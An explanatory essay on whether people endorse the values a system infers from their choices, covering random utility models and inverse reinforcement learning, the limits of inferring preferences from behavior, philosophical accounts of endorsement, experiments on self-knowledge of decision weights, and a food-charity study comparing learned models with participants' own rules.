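# Do people endorse the values a model infers from their behavior?

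## How values are inferred from choices, and what endorsing them means

Inferred values are estimates of what people care about, made by observing their behavior without asking them. Economists make such estimates to predict how buyers would respond to a new tax or price. AI researchers make them for value learning, which aims to build systems that estimate what people want and act on those estimates. People shown an estimate of their own values can agree with it, correct it or reject it. If a system shows a user its estimate of her values and she agrees, does that show the estimate was right?

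Suppose Ruth is looking for a flat. A rental website shows her pairs of flats, one cheaper and one closer to her work, and she clicks on the one she prefers. She never states what a shorter commute is worth to her, but the site calculates from her clicks that she values ten minutes off each trip at 75 euros a month. Ruth might not agree with that figure, and even if she does, her agreement may not be a good reason to let the site pick her flat.

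### From clicks to weights

The usual tool for such a calculation is the random utility model, which the American econometrician Daniel McFadden developed for choices among a few separate options. Utility is a number for how attractive an option is to a person. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

U = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + ...

The features here are rent and travel time. A preference weight is a number for how much one feature counts in the person's choices. On top of the sum comes a random part, which stands for everything else that moves the person and that the observer cannot see, such as a photograph of the kitchen. The person takes whichever option has the higher total. The observer, who sees only the features, can do no better than a probability. If the random parts follow a particular lopsided bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), the probability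 has a simple form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U_A − U_B)))

The chance of choosing A is 50% when the two utilities are equal, 73% when A's utility is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 27% when it is lower by 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P_A / P_B), equals the utility difference U_A − U_B, so an analyst can also calculate that difference from how often a person chooses A.

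Suppose that in one set of pairs flat A is 200 euros a month cheaper, while flat B has a commute that is 20 minutes shorter. Ruth chooses A 73% of the time. In another set A is only 100 euros cheaper, the commutes are as before, and she chooses A 27% of the time. Write m for the weight of 100 euros and t for the weight of 10 minutes. Then:

2m − 2t = ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1

m − 2t = ln(0.27 / 0.73) ≈ −1

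Subtracting the lower line from the upper one leaves m = 2. Substituting that gives 2t = 3, so t = 1.5. A hundred euros counts for 2 and ten minutes for 1.5, so ten minutes is worth 1.5 / 2 × 100 = 75 euros. As a check, a saving of 150 euros should offset 20 extra minutes, and a flat that is 150 euros cheaper and 20 minutes farther away does score 3 − 3 = 0.

The exchange rate of 75 euros is easier to interpret than the weights themselves, because the weights also depend on how consistently Ruth chooses. Someone with weights of 4 and 3 would also trade 75 euros for ten minutes, but would take the cheaper flat 88% of the time in the first set and 12% in the second.

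The meaning of the randomness is less settled than the arithmetic. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey two fields that separately arrived at the same formula, which yields identical percentages under either field's interpretation. In the economists' version, the person always does what is best for her, and her choices look random only because the observer doesn't know all her reasons. Ruth may pass over the cheaper flat because the other one has a balcony the observer doesn't know about. In the machine-learning version, the person herself chooses partly at random, even when nothing is hidden from the observer.

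Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. A program searches for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would make the observed behavior sensible. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

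Ruth might find her own figure hard to judge until someone converts it to an hourly rate. With 20 working days and two trips a day, ten minutes a trip comes to 400 minutes a month, so 75 euros is 11.25 euros an hour. Suppose she earns 25 euros an hour. After making exactly the same clicks, she might say the lower rate is right because she reads on the train, or she might be appalled at how little she has valued her time.

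### Why behavior does not settle the matter

Under what economists call revealed preference, what Ruth chooses is simply what she prefers, so her reaction would be irrelevant. This idea works tolerably well when people choose well, but failing to reach a goal doesn't show that a person wanted to fail. An observer who allows for mistakes has to estimate two unknowns, the person's values and their mistakes, from a single set of behavior.

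Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function, which holds what she wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes all her skill, habits and biases. The observer sees only the actions. Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always does what the person did. Ruth's behavior is therefore consistent with her detesting low rents and being very bad at avoiding them.

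Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out silly ones like that. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and found that silly explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that she wants exactly what she does at every moment and does it perfectly. A third is that she wants the opposite of what she does and always chooses the worst way to get it. A sensible account is longer because it has to include which biases she has, how strong they are and when they operate. Anyone who has a sensible account can also flip the signs of both the values and the planner to get an account of about the same length with the opposite values.

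Armstrong and Mindermann give a less outlandish example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and think, based on his confidence, that he has the winning pair. These motives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Watching Alice play other hands would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who infer motives from behavior in this way already make many assumptions.

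Ordinary web design can create the same problem for Ruth. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds two terms to the choice formula. One is attention, a multiplier for how well the person takes in the real difference between the options. The other is a default, a push toward one option regardless of its value. Suppose that ten minutes are worth 150 euros to Ruth, so her weights are 2 and 3, and that the site prints the rent in large type, which adds a constant push of 3 toward the cheaper flat. With a saving of 200 euros, the total is 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. With a saving of 100 euros, it is 2 − 6 + 3 = −1. These are the same log odds as before, so the probabilities are still 73% and 27%.

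Both explanations predict the same clicks on those pairs, but which one is true matters a great deal once the site acts for her. If ten minutes are worth 75 euros to Ruth, saving 20 minutes is worth 150, so she should take the flat that is 200 euros cheaper. If ten minutes are worth 150 euros, the saving is worth 300, so she should take the closer flat.

More clicks would separate these two explanations. If the choice were 100 euros against only ten minutes, she would take the cheaper flat 62% of the time under the first explanation and 88% under the second. But this test works only if the push is the same for every pair. Xing proves that if the default can differ from pair to pair, any set of values fits any set of choice frequencies, so further data of the same kind cannot help. An even split between two options may mean that they are close in value, or that the difference is large and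 people failed to notice it. Xing also constructs a case with three options in which the majority picks the better option in every pair, yet the standard fit ranks the second-best option first because people notice some differences more easily than others.

Other kinds of data help if the researcher makes assumptions about the chooser. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant, provided the agent follows the standard choice model in both. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which someone who only watches cannot distinguish a biased user in one environment from an unbiased user in a rescaled environment. How much an observer can learn also depends on which assumption she makes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still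 learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that this person's shortfall from the best choices shrinks over time, she can recover the favorite action in each situation but generally not how the others compare, so she could not infer Ruth's exchange rate. If she assumes that the person follows the choice formula above, she can bound the error in the whole reward function, though following that formula exactly would require the person to know perfectly what each action is worth to them.

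A related proposal concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) recommends replacing the fixed "rationality parameter", which represents how consistently people pick the better option, with one that is lower wherever cognitive bias is likely. This seems sensible, but someone has to decide where bias is likely, and they can't determine that from the choices alone.

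Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which values are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes one way to bring in outside information, which is to watch people do tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows and learn how their behavior relates to reward. This should work to the extent that people make the same kinds of mistakes in tasks whose rewards are unknown.

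The obvious source of outside information, though, is Ruth. She could say whether the large type swayed her and whether 75 euros sounds right. Armstrong and Mindermann foresaw this suggestion and doubted it. They noted that people's reports of their own values shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An answer to a question is one more piece of behavior, with its own sources of error, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make the answer worthless. Experiments can investigate how far to trust it.

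### What a "yes" can mean

Suppose the site adds a confirmation screen that shows Ruth the estimate with the question "Is this right?", and she clicks "yes". She might mean at least four things.

She may mean that the figure fits her past choices. She remembers taking the cheaper flat when the saving was large, and 75 euros sounds about right. This is a claim about what she did, and it can be true even if she regrets her choices.

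Ruth may mean that the figure matches what she thinks she values. She considers herself thrifty, so a figure that implies she is thrifty would seem right to her whether or not it matches her clicks.

She may mean that she wants decisions made this way, and that the site should therefore rank flats using a rate of 75 euros per ten minutes.

Or she may simply not care to object. The screen was between her and the listings.

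If a person endorses an inferred value only when she understands it and judges that it should guide decisions made for her, then only the wish to have decisions made this way is endorsement. Ruth might approve of a value stated as 75 euros a month but object when the same value is stated as 11.25 euros an hour. In that case she may not have understood it the first time, and it is doubtful that she endorsed anything.

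In a well-known 1971 paper, summarized in course notes from Pomona College, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished having a motive from wanting to act on it. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a certain desire to be the one that moves the person to act. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt also describes three addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wishes the craving did not move him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. The "wanton" has never considered whether he wants the craving to move him.

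Someone who watched only how often these three took the drug could infer the same strong weight for all of them. That estimate would accurately describe what moves each of them, but only the willing addict would endorse it. Ruth could be in a milder version of the unwilling addict's position. Perhaps she grew up with little money and a low rent calms her, but she wishes it mattered less to her. The figure of 75 euros would then be correct, but a site that used it would serve a motive she would like to be rid of.

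Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, went further and argued that having a desire does not give a person even a weak reason to satisfy it. "What it gives him is a problem", namely whether to identify with the desire or disown it. Many philosophers would disagree and count any desire as some reason, however slight. For a system that acts on inferred values, the disagreement is about whether a weight that Ruth disowns should be reduced or removed. Frankfurt also allowed that people may consent to their desires "in weary resignation" and not only with approval. By his standard, Ruth has accepted her thrift as her own even if she is only resigned to it. She might still prefer an assistant that did not share it, so acceptance in his sense requires less than endorsement.

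A standard worry about treating the higher-order desire as decisive is that there may be no reason to stop at the second order. The Pomona College notes include this as a question for students. Ruth's wish to be less thrifty, for example, could be one she picked up from her colleagues and would disown if she thought about it.

Reflective equilibrium is a different approach, in which no level automatically takes priority. Nelson Goodman described the idea, though not under that name, in a 1955 discussion of logic. According to the reference article *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that people justify a particular inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with judgments about particular inferences. John Rawls named the method and brought it to moral philosophy in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*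 says he began from "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain or lose. People then adjust their principles and judgments until the two agree. Norman Daniels, who developed the method after Rawls, wrote in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that people reach equilibrium when they no longer feel inclined to revise their judgments, principles or theories.

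Rawls and Daniels distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person finds principles that match her initial judgments and adjusts the few judgments that don't fit. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, and she may revise any of her initial judgments. Rawls doubted that anyone could ever complete the wide version.

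Ruth can start by comparing her choices with a principle she holds, that an hour of her time is worth the 25 euros she earns in it. At that rate, ten minutes a trip would be worth about 167 euros a month, but she has been choosing as if they were worth 75. She may decide that the principle is right and pay more to live closer to work, or that time spent reading on a train isn't lost and the principle needs an exception. She may also adjust both the principle and her choices until they agree. Psychologists have run experiments on how people make such adjustments between moral principles and cases.

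### Accept, revise, reject

A person who sees inferred values can accept, revise or reject them, and these three responses apply to every experiment on the subject. Accepting a value means letting it stand as shown. Revising means changing the number, the wording, a principle or a later choice to remove or reduce the conflict. Rejecting means refusing the value as a guide and offering no amended version.

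None of these responses settles whether the estimate was accurate. Suppose Ruth answers, "No, make it 150." She may be correcting the site's mistake, because the large type swayed her and 75 euros was never her figure. Or 75 euros may have been her figure until she decided to change it. The site should rank flats the same way in both cases, but it estimated her values wrongly only in the first. An outright refusal is just as ambiguous, since the unwilling addict would refuse an accurate estimate. And if the large type swayed Ruth without her noticing, she might well say yes to 75 euros even though the estimate was wrong.

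## Do people know their own weights? Experiments on self-knowledge of choice

Ruth can catch the site's mistakes on a confirmation screen only if she can tell a right figure from a wrong one. She would have an answer if someone asked why she chose a flat, but psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people draw on any special knowledge of their own minds when they give such answers.

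### Stockings and job applicants

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case that people do not know their own weights. In one study, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about position directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

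Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, which an outsider could do just as well. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only be repeating what everyone knows about parties. On this view, her explanation will still usually be correct when the real influence is conspicuous and plausible.

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, described in the same article, compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and said how each fact had affected their ratings, while other participants, who saw no file, guessed what the effects would be. For ratings of the applicant's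 intelligence, the readers' average reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects. (Correlations range from −1, when one set of numbers falls as the other rises, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they rise and fall together exactly.) For how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31, and for her sympathy and flexibility it was close to zero. The outsiders' guesses were about as accurate as the readers' reports on every rating, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence.

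This experiment can't show whether any particular reader knew what had moved her. Each woman read one version of the file, so the experimenters could calculate the effect of the spilled coffee only by comparing groups. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also objected that the comparison with outsiders is confounded. People who knew exactly what had moved them would agree with any outsider who guessed correctly, so agreement alone doesn't show that they were guessing too. Nisbett and Wilson were candid about another limitation, which is that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They were bad at finding them. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.)

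### A test that allows for shortcuts

Another line of research, called policy capturing, did estimate weights for one person at a time. A researcher gives someone a long series of cases to judge, fits a weighted sum to the judgments, and compares the fitted weights (the person's "policy") with the weights the person states. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early work in 1971. The fitted and stated weights often matched poorly, and many psychologists took this as further evidence that people don't know their own minds.

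But such a study compares the results of a statistical analysis and an interview, and either can go wrong (Rakow, 2014, *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*). Suppose Ruth chooses the flat that is better on more of the features she cares about, and accurately reports that rent and travel time matter equally to her. A saving of 20 euros then counts as much for her as a saving of 200. A weighted sum that uses the size of each difference assumes the larger saving counts for more, so it may give her unequal weights. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that Ruth doesn't know how she chooses.

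*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies, with 1,144 American participants, that allow for such shortcuts. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between two options, with a table listing nine attributes of each. Two of these studies used imaginary rental homes, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The researchers asked participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't warn them that they would have to describe it afterward.

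The researchers considered three shortcuts. A person might base her choice on one attribute alone, give equal weight to every attribute she cares about, or consider only which option is better on an attribute and not by how much. Some of these can be combined, which makes six methods including the full weighted sum. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices, with a penalty for the more flexible methods because they can fit almost anything. When tested on simulated choosers whose methods were known, the procedure identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them. Only 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum, which earlier studies had assumed everyone used.

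The questions afterward were equally flexible. Participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most. Someone who had considered only size could say so without inventing percentages for the other attributes.

For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. They also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted 0.44. Only three of them predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior faculty were the furthest off, predicting 0.32 on average.

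Part of this success was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute and could get a perfect score by naming it. Without single-attribute users, the averages fall, but only to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported all the shortcuts they had or hadn't used, compared with about 17% for guessing. The experts' average prediction on this question was almost exactly right.

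The remaining two studies made the comparison with outsiders stricter. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, then reported that person's weights and earned a bonus for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below what the choosers had achieved without a bonus. So the choosers knew something about their own weights that observers didn't infer from the choices, even with an incentive to be accurate.

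Morris and colleagues think this was probably introspection, but they can't rule out that people relied on other private information, such as memories of homes they had rented. This alternative is less likely because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race. The distinction hardly matters for a rental website, because either way Ruth has information that the site can't get from her clicks.

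These results can be reconciled with the stockings experiment. The attributes in a table are conspicuous and are plausible reasons for choosing a home, so Nisbett and Wilson would also have expected people to report their influence fairly accurately. The position of a pair of stockings is neither conspicuous nor a plausible reason for choosing it. Ruth's large type is more like the position of the stockings, and she could know that she had cared more about rent than about travel time without knowing that the type size had contributed. Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers would use subtle visual cues to change how people choose and then see whether those people can report the change.

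### Why other studies give lower figures

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, found a correlation of only about 0.5 between the weights people said they gave to attributes and the weights fitted to their choices. Using a method they call the Knowledge of Weights paradigm, they had participants make 14 choices, each among three homes with six attributes, and then divide 100% among the attributes according to how much each had influenced them. The average correlation was 0.54, and it was 0.53 when the same people did a new version a day or two later. In a second study, with different participants, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.51 across homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners.

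Much of the difference from Morris and colleagues comes from what each team correlated. Morris and colleagues correlated reported weights with the weights reflected in choices across attributes, within each person. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated them across people, one attribute at a time. Suppose Ruth's choices reflect weights of 60% for rent, 30% for travel time and 10% for size, and she reports 50, 40 and 10. Sam's choices reflect 50, 40 and 10, and he reports 60, 30 and 10. Under the first method, Ruth and Sam would both score 0.92. Under the second, the correlation for rent would be −1, because Ruth gives rent more weight than Sam does but says she gives it less.

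People can therefore score high on the within-person comparison just by knowing what nearly everyone cares about. The comparison across people is a harder test and closer to what a rental site needs. We can already guess that Ruth cares about rent, so the site needs information about how she differs from its other users.

A correlation of 0.5 is also better than it sounds, because the method makes a perfect score impossible. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who always chose exactly according to their stated weights, the simulated people scored only 0.59 to 0.65. The real participants scored lower in all four domains, but the difference was statistically significant only for homes. *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*, an earlier poster about the same research, reported 0.65 and 0.68 for the two sessions with homes. The published figures are lower because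 the final analysis corrects for the requirement that percentages add up to 100.

The repeated sessions give reason to doubt that the fitted weights are the truth and the stated weights only an attempt to match them. Stated weights from the two sessions had an average correlation of 0.76 with each other, while fitted weights had only 0.47. The fitted weights predicted 93% of the choices they were calculated from, compared with 82% for the stated weights. But for choices made in the other session, the stated weights did nearly as well, predicting 81% compared with about 83% for the fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of the instability to people applying their preferences inconsistently, rather than to measurement error. Either way, if Ruth disagrees with a figure that the site has calculated from a dozen clicks, there is little reason to assume that she is the one who is mistaken.

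People did worse when they chose among schools. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports four studies in which people chose among imaginary high schools for their children. The average correlations between stated and fitted weights ranged from 0.45 to 0.54, while simulated people with perfect self-knowledge scored between 0.69 and 0.79. The method's noise doesn't explain this substantial gap. In 16 to 21% of decisions, a person's stated weights would have led to a different school than the fitted weights.

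One of the school studies also gave participants an overall grade for each school from an invented rating website. Depending on the version, their fitted weights for this grade averaged 12 to 17%, but they reported only 6 to 12%. They may have been reluctant to think that a stranger's grade had swayed them. But some of the gap could be an artifact of the fitting procedure, which pulls very small weights up toward the average.

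The lowest figure comes from an undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), in which 471 people made 27 choices between foods that differed on nine attributes, and also ranked the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that most influenced their choices, compared with the 11% expected by chance. People may know very little about why they choose the foods they do, but the way the study measured self-knowledge could also have lowered the figure. Matching the top attribute is a strict test, since a person whose two largest weights are 31% and 30% can fail it by swapping them. Twenty-seven choices are also few for nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that they needed about that many to measure one person's weights accurately. Farber also could not identify any systematic strategy in 54% of the participants, who may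 have had no stable top attribute to report.

Cash and Oppenheimer warn that making people choose 100 times or more probably tires them and pushes them toward deciding on one attribute, which they might not do in ordinary life. If so, the homes task may have encouraged the strategy that is easiest to report. But Cash and Oppenheimer's own method can't assign anyone a weight near 100%, so it will underestimate how much rent matters to a person who considers only rent.

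### Recognizing a policy without being able to state it

In all these experiments, people have to put numbers on their weights, but on a confirmation screen Ruth only has to recognize a number, which may be easier. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that many people could pick out their own fitted policy from a set that included other people's, although the weights they had stated matched it poorly. One explanation is that people have a fair sense of what influences them but are bad at turning it into percentages. Ruth might not know whether rent counts for 40% or 60% of her decision, yet see at once that a chart with a tall bar for parking isn't hers.

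Research on doctors gives less support to this explanation. Harries's doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), analyzed how British family doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to hypothetical patients. On average, only four of the 12 or 13 available facts about a patient influenced a doctor's decisions. The doctors' stated policies matched the policies fitted to their decisions moderately well, but the doctors overrated the importance of some facts. Harries tested and rejected the idea that doctors have insight into their policies but can't express it. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 family doctors tried to pick out their own policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had fitted to their decisions. Doctors might be expected to remember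 what they had said, so this suggests that their stated policies were not firmly held beliefs either.

Harries found that doctors' stated weights matched which facts they chose to look at better than they matched which facts changed their decisions, which is a clue to where stated weights come from. If Ruth always opens the photograph of the garden, she may sincerely say that gardens matter to her, even if no garden has ever changed her choice.

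How well people recognize their own policy must also depend on the alternatives they are shown. If the other policies belong to people with very different priorities, Ruth can find hers just by knowing what she cares about most. She would need much finer knowledge to pick 75 euros from a list that also contained 60 and 90. A confirmation screen with only one figure doesn't test that knowledge, since she might have said yes to any of the three. People sometimes accept answers that an experimenter has secretly switched. To find out whether Ruth recognizes her own weight, a site could show her several figures and ask her to choose one, as researchers on food donation have done by having participants choose between a fitted model and rules the participants wrote themselves.

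### Who knows their weights, and when

People probably find it easier to report on fewer attributes. In the home studies by Morris and colleagues, the screen always showed nine attributes, but people differed in how many they used, and those who used only one could usually name it. The number of attributes used can't be the whole explanation, though, because people who used several were still much more accurate about homes than about films.

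Familiarity with a choice helps less than one would expect. Cash and Oppenheimer repeated their first school study with parents whose oldest child was of high-school age, for whom choosing a school was a practical concern. Their average correlation was 0.54, against 0.52 for a mixed group of parents and non-parents. All of these choices were hypothetical, so people who have thought hard about a real school choice might do better. Farber found that people who knew more about food were more likely to choose systematically, but this doesn't show that they knew how they were choosing.

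People vary widely in how accurately they know their own weights, and nobody has found a good way to predict who will be accurate. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, scores ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. The researchers also measured reasoning ability, attention, and how well people thought they understood themselves, but none of these reliably predicted accuracy. In the Knowledge of Weights studies, people rated their confidence in their stated weights at around 80 out of 100. If Ruth tells the site that she is sure, her confidence may be weak evidence that she is right.

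### Accurate reports of weights one would rather not have

These experiments test whether people know how they chose, and not whether they would want to choose that way.

Cash and Oppenheimer told participants to report the weights they had used, not how important each attribute now seemed. People may find it hard to separate the two. Harries found evidence that doctors' stated policies drew partly on an ideal of how one ought to decide, and the doctors agreed with each other more in how they said they decided than in how they actually decided. A doctor who overstates the weight she has given to smoking in past prescriptions may still be right about how she wants to prescribe. If so, a system that changed her statement to match her record would discard the weight she endorses.

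Accurate self-knowledge seems to have some practical value. In another Knowledge of Weights study, people chose one of three songs from descriptions and then listened to all three. Only 40% enjoyed their chosen song the most. Among the rest, those whose stated and fitted weights were further apart tended to miss out on more enjoyment. However, the correlation was weak (0.22), and the researchers had not planned to analyze this group separately.

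The experiments provide much less evidence about whether people approve of how they choose. Morris and colleagues asked participants both whether they had used each shortcut and whether one should use it, but left the answers to the second question out of their analysis. A participant could have accurately reported choosing homes by size alone and still said that one shouldn't choose that way.

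## Food donation: choosing between a learned model and one's own rules

In a study at a food charity in Pittsburgh, fifteen people each compared two models of how they thought donated food should be shared out, one fitted to their choices and one they had written themselves. Each person picked the model that would vote on their behalf in the charity's new allocation system. Because the model was meant to guide real decisions, picking one comes close to endorsing it.

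The charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organizations such as shelters and food pantries. Staff called dispatchers chose the recipient of each donation by hand, sometimes more than 100 times a day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that nobody had planned this imbalance. Dispatchers tended, for example, to think of organizations they had helped recently. A model fitted to their records might have inferred that they valued giving food to the same few places.

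### Two models of each person

Lee and colleagues recruited 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, 15 of whom completed every session. In the first session, participants saw pairs of recipient organizations and chose which should get a donation. The organizations differed in how far away they were, how many clients they had, how poor their clients' neighborhoods were, and how recently and how often they had received food. Each person made 40 to 50 choices while thinking aloud, and the researchers fitted a random utility model with one weight for each factor. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the random utility model was the most accurate.

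In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They decided how many points an organization should get for each level of poverty, travel time and so on, and the organization with the most points would get the food. They tested their rules on three to five pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen participants then chose to answer another 50 to 100 pairs so that the researchers could refit the models learned from their answers.

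Before the third session, everyone answered the same 50 new pairs, and the researchers used the answers to test both models. Participants then saw the models as graphs labeled "Model X" and "Model Y". The researchers described both as the participant's own creation, so that nobody would favor or distrust one for coming from a computer. Participants went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer, and worked out on paper how each model had scored the two organizations. The researchers revealed which model was which only after the participant had chosen one. This took 60 to 90 minutes, so these participants had a much better chance of understanding what they were approving than Ruth would have on a confirmation screen.

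Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

### Prediction and endorsement

Lee and colleagues report accuracy for 14 of the 15, because one person who chose the learned model had not completed the test pairs. On average, the learned models predicted 83% of the new answers, and people's own rules predicted 78%. The learned model was more accurate for ten people, the rules were more accurate for three, and the two tied for one. Participants had seen where each model went wrong, so accuracy probably influenced their choices and could account for most of them. It can't account for all of them, because five of the 14 chose their rules, and at least two of those five must have chosen rules that were no more accurate than the learned model.

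One of them was R2, who directed a shelter and food pantry. The learned model predicted 45 of his 50 answers and his own rules only 38, but he chose the rules. He believed policy should come from principles, and he trusted the process of writing rules more than his case-by-case answers. Since he distrusted those answers, the learned model's greater accuracy in predicting them didn't count in its favor.

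The other four who chose their own rules objected to what the learned models contained. For example, a learned model might give larger organizations more points when the participant thought size was unimportant.

F3, a decision-maker on the charity's staff, felt a conflict like R2's but resolved it the other way. Her rules favored organizations in poor, low-income areas, but the pairs made her think of day-to-day operations, and she answered them by focusing on practical matters such as travel time. She chose the learned model, which was also more accurate (92% against 86%). She said her rules appealed to her as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Her choice could reflect endorsement or the resignation that Frankfurt also counted as acceptance.

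People's views changed along the way. V1, a volunteer, had sometimes favored larger organizations and sometimes smaller ones, but decided while writing rules that size should not matter. V1 then tested this principle on the next set of pairs. If the earlier choices had roughly balanced out, a linear model would have given size a weight near zero both before and after this decision, so the weight would not have reflected V1's change from wavering to holding a principle.

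This revision makes the ten-to-five result hard to generalize. Many participants built the learned model after their rules, so only the model reflected their latest thinking. Most of those who chose it were probably endorsing values inferred from choices they had made after working out their principles. They might have been less willing to endorse a model of their first 40 choices. The timing may also have made the rules look less accurate than they were, because participants gave the test answers after they had reconsidered. The 15 participants were also volunteers, nearly all white, who cared enough about the charity to keep coming back over the course of a year.

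A larger experiment also found that people do not always prefer the more accurate profile of themselves. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had 450 people judge moral dilemmas and 449 choose between films, with 20 choices each. A language model wrote ten named dimensions for each topic, such as "emotional depth" for films. After each choice, two-thirds of the participants saw three guesses about what it implied. Some could keep or remove each guess, and others could change its strength. At the end, these participants compared two profiles of themselves, one based on their choices alone and one that also used their corrections.

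On average, people preferred the corrected profile in both subject areas and with both kinds of correction. In three of the four cases, the corrections also improved predictions of choices the researchers had held back, by between 2.3 and 4.5 percentage points. When people could only keep or remove guesses about films, accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points, yet they still clearly preferred the corrected profile. They may have liked it because it contained their own edits, or because it described tastes that 20 choices were too few to reveal. The comparison between preference and accuracy is also slightly loose, because Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated accuracy with settings they had tuned afterward, not the ones used to produce the profiles people saw.

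### Straight lines and thresholds

People may fail to recognize a model that predicts them well because it has the wrong shape. In a weighted sum, every extra unit of a feature counts the same, so its graph is a straight line. The rules that participants wrote for the food charity often moved in steps. (Some of them liked the straight lines better once they saw both.)

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Steps were common here too, with ten people using thresholds or other nonlinear rules. One person counted dependents only as "some" or "none", because they thought losing a parent was terrible whether it happened to one child or two. Some ignored small differences in waiting time. Another went by years of life gained, and considered dependents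 only if the patients were close on that. Another counted each patient's advantages. One gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar, which no fixed weight can represent.

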